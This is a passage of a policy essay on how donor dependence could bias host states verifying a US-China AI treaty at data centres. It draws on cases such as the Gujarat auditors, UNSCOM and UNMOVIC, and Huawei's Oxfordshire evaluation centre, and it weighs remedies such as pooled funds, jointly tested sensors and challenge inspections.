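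The reform did not end the problem. At plants with randomly assigned auditors, 39 per cent of the dust readings still fell just under the limit, against 14 per cent in the engineers' checks. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that rewarding accuracy helped by itself. The pollution these auditors reported fell over the first year, then jumped when the bonus for accurate readings began in the second. That comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

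Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants.

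The fall in pollution therefore depended on the regulator using the reports. If a treaty's members ignored reports of breaches, they could not expect companies to change their behaviour, however honest the host states were.

Gujarat's auditors also knew that their figures could be checked. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, but it rarely examined the reports closely because it already thought them worthless. The possibility of a check did little to keep auditors honest until someone started checking. There were tentative signs that after the engineers had rechecked an auditor's reading, that auditor became more accurate at plants outside the new system too.

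### Election observers

International election observers, like arms inspectors, enter a country with its permission and publish findings that may embarrass its government. Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, analysed more than 600 observer missions in *Monitoring Democracy* (2012). Observers tended to be more lenient towards countries that received more foreign aid, which suggests that they considered their sponsors' relations with those countries. Organisations with less democratic members were also more lenient. Observers also seemed to soften their criticism when there was violence before an election, perhaps because they feared that a harsh verdict would cause more.

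This last motive could affect a national authority that nobody had bribed or threatened. If relations between Washington and Beijing were tense, an official might delay a report for fear of worsening a crisis. The delay would be biased only if the official held back reports about one power's companies more readily than reports about the other's.

Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013 shows how far observers can differ. A delegation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and the European Parliament said it had seen a free, fair and transparent process around election day. The election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found serious flaws and rated the count negatively in 58 per cent of the polling stations where it observed counting. Many of the same European countries belonged to all three organisations, so their governments'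 interests cannot fully explain the disagreement. The OSCE's team had been in the country for weeks and used standard forms, while the parliamentary delegation came for a short visit.

The observers in Kelley's data mostly came from outside the country they observed, and often from the governments that gave it aid. A host state would instead be a recipient checking the donor's company. Her results are therefore better evidence about donors inspecting friends, such as an American official reviewing a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, than about recipients inspecting donors. But they show that observers who depend on their reputation for honesty can still let politics affect their findings.

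### States and their digital suppliers

The evidence on digital suppliers is the closest in subject to AI assistance, but some of it is about how governments use surveillance equipment, not whether they favour the seller. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* that Huawei projects in autocracies led to more internet shutdowns, filtering and arrests over online posts. They found no such effect in democracies.

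Cause is as hard to establish here as with UN votes. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition systems, especially in years of unrest. Such governments might well vote with China on human rights even if they had bought their systems elsewhere.

The September 2022 election for head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, is some evidence that recipients do not favour the donor. Member states voted by secret ballot. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won 139 of the 172 votes, and Rashid Ismailov, a Russian and former Huawei executive, won 25. According to a widely quoted estimate, Huawei had built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, and Africa alone has more than 50 states. Most countries with Huawei equipment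 must therefore have voted for the American. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier may have lost Ismailov votes, and a secret ballot protects a government from its supplier in a way that a signed inspection report would not.

Cases where someone had to make a finding about a supplier are more useful. In January 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and equipped, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to the newspaper, the Union's technicians discovered the transfers in January 2017, and the organisation replaced the servers without commenting publicly. China denied the story, as did Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union's Commission, during a visit to Beijing in February 2018. In 2019 the Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei.

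The public evidence does not settle whether Le Monde's story was right. If it was, the African Union found a serious breach by its donor, protected itself and kept quiet, as the argument from dependence predicts. Otherwise, the denial was honest. The same uncertainty would arise under a treaty, because outsiders could not distinguish a host state that hides a breach from one that has found nothing.

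Britain behaved differently. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where engineers examine its equipment for security flaws. The engineers need British security clearance, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chairs the board that oversees the centre. Although Huawei pays for the centre and employs its staff, the board reported serious defects in the company's engineering in 2019 and said it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks. It did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. Huawei accepted much of the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion on improvements.

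The Huawei centre shows that engineers paid by a company can still report against it when someone else oversees them. But Britain is rich, has skilled intelligence agencies and is a close ally of the United States. It had less to fear from China than Laos would, and perhaps stood to gain favour with the United States.

Ireland is a better test of dependence on American companies. Many of them have their European headquarters there, and they pay a large share of the country's corporate tax. Under European Union law, Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator of their use of personal data, but regulators in other member states can object to its draft decisions. In December 2020 the Commission proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other regulators objected, the board on which they all sit ordered a higher fine, and the Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million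 in 2021. In 2022 the Commission proposed no fine for transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States. The board insisted on one, and the Commission fined Meta, which owns both services, €1.2 billion.

The Irish officials gave legal reasons for their proposals, and regulators can disagree about a fine without being biased. The officials had also found against the company in both cases, so if dependence made Ireland lenient, it affected the penalty more than the finding. Ireland depended on investment rather than aid, but a state hosting a large American data centre would be in a similar position.

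### How much carries over to verification

The evidence that is closest to AI verification consists of only a few cases, while the large studies concern behaviour that is less similar.

| Evidence, closest first | What is like AI verification | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union, Britain and Ireland | Officials or engineers judge a foreign supplier they depend on | A few cases in which nobody can isolate the effect of dependence | Mixed |
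| Gujarat auditors | They report facts about firms that can cost them work | Private auditors, small fees | Strong leniency, much reduced by the reform |
| Election observers | They publish findings that governments dislike | Often sent by donors, not recipients | Some leniency towards sponsors' friends |
| India's votes on Iran | A finding of breach, with technology at stake | The breach was by the donor's adversary | Sided with the donor, for unclear reasons |
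| Aid and UN votes | Recipients may fear losing help | Votes express opinions, not facts | Small shift towards the United States, mixed results for China |

A government can easily give a donor its vote in the General Assembly, since the vote seldom changes anything and nobody can prove it wrong. Yet even large increases in American aid seem to have changed only one or two votes in a hundred, and Chinese money did not reliably change any. This might suggest that aid would hardly affect verification, where a false report could damage a government's reputation.

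But a finding of breach matters far more to the donor than a vote in the General Assembly. The United States can ignore another lost vote on a symbolic resolution, but a report that an American company had trained a forbidden model could cost the company billions of dollars and give China a reason to leave the treaty. A donor would offer or threaten much more to prevent such a report, just as the United States gave more aid to Council members in years of crisis. The small effects of aid on General Assembly votes are therefore a poor guide to the most serious cases.

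Donors can also see every recorded vote, so they know whom to reward. They have a harder time rewarding silence about a breach, because they may not know whether the host state ignored it or never noticed it. Punishing a critical report is easier, since its source is usually obvious.

The possibility that others will check a finding encourages honesty, but in Gujarat it made little difference until someone actually checked. In Ireland, other regulators could read the file and had the power to object. A host state is therefore most likely to be lenient about a small data centre that no inspectorate visits and no foreign intelligence service watches.

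## Could help be arranged so that its source matters less?

The closest precedent is the search for banned weapons in Iraq, where the United Nations replaced one inspectorate with another that depended less on governments. The Security Council set up the first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), after the Gulf War of 1991. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But national governments lent it most of its staff, kept paying them, and also supplied equipment.

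The United States took advantage of this to spy. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the security services. UNSCOM apparently knew about that operation, which could help it find hidden weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a second operation, which The Washington Post described in March 1999. The American technicians who installed and ran some of the monitoring equipment had hidden antennas in it, which picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the newspaper, UNSCOM did not know, and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman admitted the United States had gathered intelligence but said it had all been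 to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

Even the UN's own view was disputed. In January the Washington Post had reported that, according to confidants of Secretary-General Kofi Annan, he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American intelligence. In the United Nations statement *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected this account of his views.

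The Arms Control Association thought these reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, although they did not show that its findings about weapons were wrong. Nor did they drive its inspectors out of Iraq, since the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A national authority that used American monitoring equipment in a Chinese-run data centre could lose its credibility in the same way, even if all its findings were true.

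### What the second inspectorate changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, drew up an organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published the following April. Under the plan, most of the staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts paid by their governments could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. UNMOVIC would also train its own inspectors.

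Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but only by passing it to Blix and one small office, and UNMOVIC would give none back. UNMOVIC's budget came from Iraqi oil sales, according to its *Basic facts*, so no donor could threaten to stop paying.

These rules probably helped UNMOVIC reach its own conclusions. In February 2003, while the United States was pressing for war and giving the inspectors intelligence, Blix told the Security Council that they had found no banned weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles either. Blix's independence and worldwide attention may have mattered as much as the staff contracts.

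The change left several problems in place. UNMOVIC still needed governments for intelligence, satellite images and some equipment. The plan also let UNMOVIC's staff tell intelligence agencies what information would be useful, which might help an agency guess where they planned to look. As inspectors arrived in Baghdad in 2002, Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. He promised to remove any he found, but an inspector could sign an employment contract and still secretly work for someone else.

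New staff rules did not win political support either. China, France and Russia had not backed the resolution that created UNMOVIC, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *More Preparations Without Progress for UNMOVIC* (2000) notes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* reports that Iraq was still refusing to admit inspectors when the Council approved the plan. Iraq let them in only in November 2002, under threat of war.

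### A fund that mixes the money

If several donors pay into one fund, a host state can't tell whose money bought its servers. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, suggests starting such a fund, called the Global Fund for AI, with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries that have almost no AI to reach a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models. It would support AI capacity in general, not inspections.

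Suppose the United States gave $400 million to a $1 billion fund that supported 50 countries equally. Each country would get $20 million, $8 million of it American. The United States could not withdraw that $8 million from one host that had reported an American company without leaving the fund and taking the same amount from each of the 49 others. That would be much harder to justify than delaying one export licence.

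The proposed fund would publish all its decisions and each donor's contributions, which is reasonable because recipients and the public should be able to spot conflicts of interest. The weak point is that donors would sit on the steering committee, alongside UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. A donor could use its seat to argue against a grant to a host that had embarrassed it. Independent experts would assess each proposal, which would make such an objection easier to notice but would not prevent it.

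The UN also wants to match countries with in-kind contributions, such as computing credits. Companies might provide these at cost, or for less than the market price, in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A ministry with free computing time from Microsoft or Alibaba would know who supplied it and who could stop it.

Some of the report's other ideas for raising money might do more for impartiality, though the UN suggests them for different reasons. One is for large technology platforms to voluntarily give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. On $1 trillion of annual sales, that would raise $100 million to $500 million a year without any government money. But many of those platforms are American, and a fund that relied on them might hesitate to upset them.

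Bonds look more promising. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. If an AI fund did the same, a donor that stopped paying because of an inspection report would be breaking a legal commitment.

Even the full $3 billion would not free countries from foreign suppliers. Divided equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, it would give each about $33 million, roughly a tenth of the price of 10,000 H100 chips.

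Guterres named that $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026 and said it was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, UN News (2026) reported. In Shanghai in July he asked governments to support the fund and said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. It is unclear how much governments have pledged to the fund, or whether Washington or Beijing would contribute. China's nomination shows support for the network, which would cost China little and give its universities a part in the training.

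Governments met in Geneva that month for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs called sustained investment essential, but their call does not commit anyone to pay for it.

The UN has begun to offer some help on a small scale. In September it launched an online tool that guides a government through writing a national AI strategy, and Lesotho was the first country to use it. UN ODET's programme for the event, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, lists a Microsoft data centre director as moderator of the launch session and an executive of the Emirati company G42 on the panel. Speaking at an event does not give either company control over Lesotho's plans, but a government that asks the UN for neutral advice on compute may still meet firms that want to sell it compute.

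### One class with teachers from both countries

Joint training would address the problem of inspectors understanding one country's equipment better than the other's. American and Chinese engineers would teach the same class, using both Nvidia and Huawei servers. For the final exam, they could hide the same breach in two mock data centres. If students found it in 70 per cent of attempts on the Nvidia servers but only 40 per cent on the Huawei ones, the teachers would know to add more training on Huawei equipment.

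This would be cheap. Training 200 officials a year would cost $4 million, assuming $20,000 each. The difficulty would be getting the two countries' engineers into one room with the right equipment. American export rules might require a licence before an American could explain some of the technology to Chinese colleagues, and Washington has warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Both companies would also want to keep quiet about weaknesses in their own products, which inspectors most need to know about.

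The inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by running the course itself, as UNMOVIC did, and hiring teachers from both countries. UNMOVIC's plan also called for lessons on national sensitivities and handling hostile situations. But a well-trained official might still be afraid to report the donor's company.

### Instruments that both sides can take apart

A monitoring device is easier to trust if the people who fear it can take it apart. The inspectorate would publish the full design of, say, a sensor that records how hard a group of chips is working. A factory would make 100 sensors. China and the United States would each choose 20 at random to take apart, and the inspectorate would assign the other 60 to data centres at random.

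If the American factory had secretly altered ten of the 100 sensors, China would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one. If it had altered only one, China's chance would be 20 per cent. But random assignment would protect the data centres too. If a Chinese-run site needed two sensors, the altered one would have only a 2 per cent chance of ending up there.

These figures hold only if engineers can recognise an altered device. A hidden antenna is fairly easy to find, but a change inside a chip may take months of laboratory work to detect or escape notice entirely. The devices must also remain unaltered after they are checked. In Iraq, the technicians who hid the antennas also installed and operated the equipment, so a check at the factory would have missed anything they added later. The inspectorate would therefore have to remove some sensors from working data centres each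 year and let both sides examine those too. If each sensor cost $20,000, the first 40 would cost $800,000, plus the engineers' time.

An alternative is to install an American and a Chinese sensor side by side. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, partly to compare their methods. If two sensors in a data centre gave different readings, nobody would know at once which was wrong, but the inspectorate would have a reason to visit.

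### Inspectors who write their own reports

A host state that fears its donor would be safer if it did not have to accuse the donor itself. International inspectors could visit the data centre, reach a finding and send it to all the treaty's members. The host's officials would still escort the inspectors and hand over records, but the host could truthfully tell an angry donor that it had not written the report.

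Suppose 500 large data centres each received two one-week visits a year from a team of four. That would take 4,000 weeks of work, or 160 inspectors who each spent 25 weeks a year in the field. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year in pay, travel and support, the annual total would be $40 million, about the price of 1,300 H100s.

Inspectors could also rotate between countries. UNMOVIC had only one country to inspect, so its resident inspectors rotated between Baghdad and New York. An AI inspectorate could move people from Malaysia to Brazil after a year or two, before they grew too friendly with a data centre's staff. They would lose local knowledge with each move, such as which engineer keeps the old maintenance logs. Rotation would also do nothing about inspectors who hoped to work for Microsoft or Huawei. Their contracts could bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected,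 but that would put off some good candidates.

Host states could still interfere by refusing particular inspectors, as both the nuclear and the chemical weapons inspectorates allow. A host that depended on the United States might turn down every Chinese engineer, so an AI treaty would need to limit refusals.

### A right to demand a visit

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it. With a similar right under an AI treaty, China could ask for an inspection of an American-run data centre in Malaysia that it thought Malaysian officials were ignoring, and the United States could do the same for a Chinese-run one.

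The convention gives a host at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and up to 108 more hours before it must let them into the site. That can add up to five days, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in about three. An AI treaty would need shorter limits and a rule that the operator must preserve its records from the moment a state demands a visit. UNMOVIC had the right to arrive without notice, but Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and few governments would volunteer for such terms.

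Visits could be expensive for the data centre's owner. If a visit stopped all 10,000 chips for a day, and each chip normally earned $2 an hour, the owner would lose $480,000. The owner might also worry about trade secrets. To discourage harassment, the treaty could let each power demand only a few visits a year.

In the convention's first 25 years, however, no member demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because each feared a demand in return or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A state that demands an inspection also has to know where to look. American intelligence agencies and chip companies probably know more about most host states' data centres than China does, so the United States could make better use of an equal right to demand inspections.

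### Separating the checks from the chips

The government that pays for a host's inspections should not be able to influence those inspections through the host's supply of chips. At present, the American official with the final say over who builds Panama's cargo-checking system is also in charge of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains.

The first step in separating aid from inspection would be to pay for the national authority from a treaty budget to which all members contributed. The authority would keep its register on its own servers instead of renting space from a company it inspects. These might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than servers for training AI. The donor would promise not to change licences or cloud services because of an inspection finding. If it refused the host a licence within a year of a critical report, it would have to give its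 reasons in writing.

A donor could easily find another reason to withdraw its services, such as a smuggling case, so insurance might protect the host better than a promise. In the earlier example, the host kept quiet because it expected to lose $5 million by reporting and only $2 million by staying silent. If a common reserve repaid 80 per cent of the lost services, the expected loss from reporting would fall to $1 million, making reporting the better choice.

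The reserve would have to pay out whatever reason the donor gave, since a dispute about motives could last for years. It would also need enough money to be credible. Cash cannot restart a hospital's records system immediately, so the host would still need a backup.

### A host with two data centres

Suppose the host with one American-run and one Chinese-run data centre relies on the United States for its government's AI services and most of its officials' training. It is then likely to be lenient with the American site.

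| Route of bias | What would help most | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing compute or services | Inspectors who write their own reports, and a reserve that repays losses | The donor could press the host to delay visits |
| Tools that work better on some hardware | Instruments that both powers have tested on both makes of chip | Flaws too well hidden for either side to find |
| One-sided training | Joint courses on both countries' equipment | Weaknesses that the makers keep secret |
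| Donor access to the host's data | The authority's own computers and a ban on sharing files with the donor | Spies, and tips about only one side |
| Officials' career ties | Rotation, and limits on later jobs | Local officials, who cannot rotate abroad |

A pooled fund would reduce the host's fear only for the services it paid for. If the host's hospitals still ran on an American company's cloud, Washington could threaten to cut them off, even if the money for the inspections came from a neutral source.

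The remedies work better together. On the earlier figures, an inspectorate that made its own findings would learn of 62 per cent of breaches at the American site and 77 per cent at the Chinese one. If the reserve also made the host confident enough to report seven in ten of the American breaches it noticed, instead of four in ten, the inspectorate would learn of 71 per cent of breaches at the American site.

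Suppose each power could also demand visits, and these caught a quarter of the breaches that everyone else had missed. The chances of detection would rise to 78 and 83 per cent. But if American intelligence were good enough to catch half of the missed breaches at the Chinese site, the chance there would be almost 89 per cent instead of 83. The right to demand visits would then make the checks more thorough but less equal. An inspectorate could partly correct this by choosing some sites at random.

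### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The United States opposes UN control of AI. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that he had taken the same position at the Security Council in September 2025. When the Council discussed the risks of the most advanced AI in September 2026, he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

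The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China called for shared global governance at that meeting. This is closer to Guterres's position. In November he asked the Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

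But a country can support global governance without supporting inspectors. China has put its effort into WAICO, which has no known power to inspect anyone. China might offer WAICO as the place to train a treaty's officials, but the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai for that.

The United States and China could get around both objections by setting up a separate inspectorate by treaty, with neither the UN nor WAICO in charge, and inviting host states to join. Both already belong to the chemical weapons inspectorate, which is not part of the UN, and accept its visits. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which shows that Washington will make at least modest arrangements directly with Beijing.

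The United States and China would probably find jointly tested instruments the easiest remedy to agree on, because each has reason to fear the other's devices and could examine them without having to trust anyone. They might also accept a right to demand visits, since both have already agreed to one for chemical weapons.

Both powers would find separation much harder to accept, because they would lose influence that they have spent years and billions of dollars acquiring. Through its licences, Washington already learns a good deal about who uses American chips abroad, and some supporters of the exports programme see customers' dependence as an advantage. Chinese state banks would have to give up contract terms that let them call a default when a borrower acts against Chinese interests.

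The pooled fund may not need American or Chinese money. Europe, Japan and the Gulf states could pay for it, and Washington and Beijing would then have no contributions to withdraw. The fund could not replace American or Chinese chips, but it could easily pay for joint courses, instruments and inspectors' salaries.

The United States currently has less reason than China to want neutral arrangements, because most of the advanced chips in host states are American and Americans hold most of the information about them. It would have more reason if Huawei began to export AI chips in large numbers, since American officials would then have to rely on host states to learn how those chips were used.
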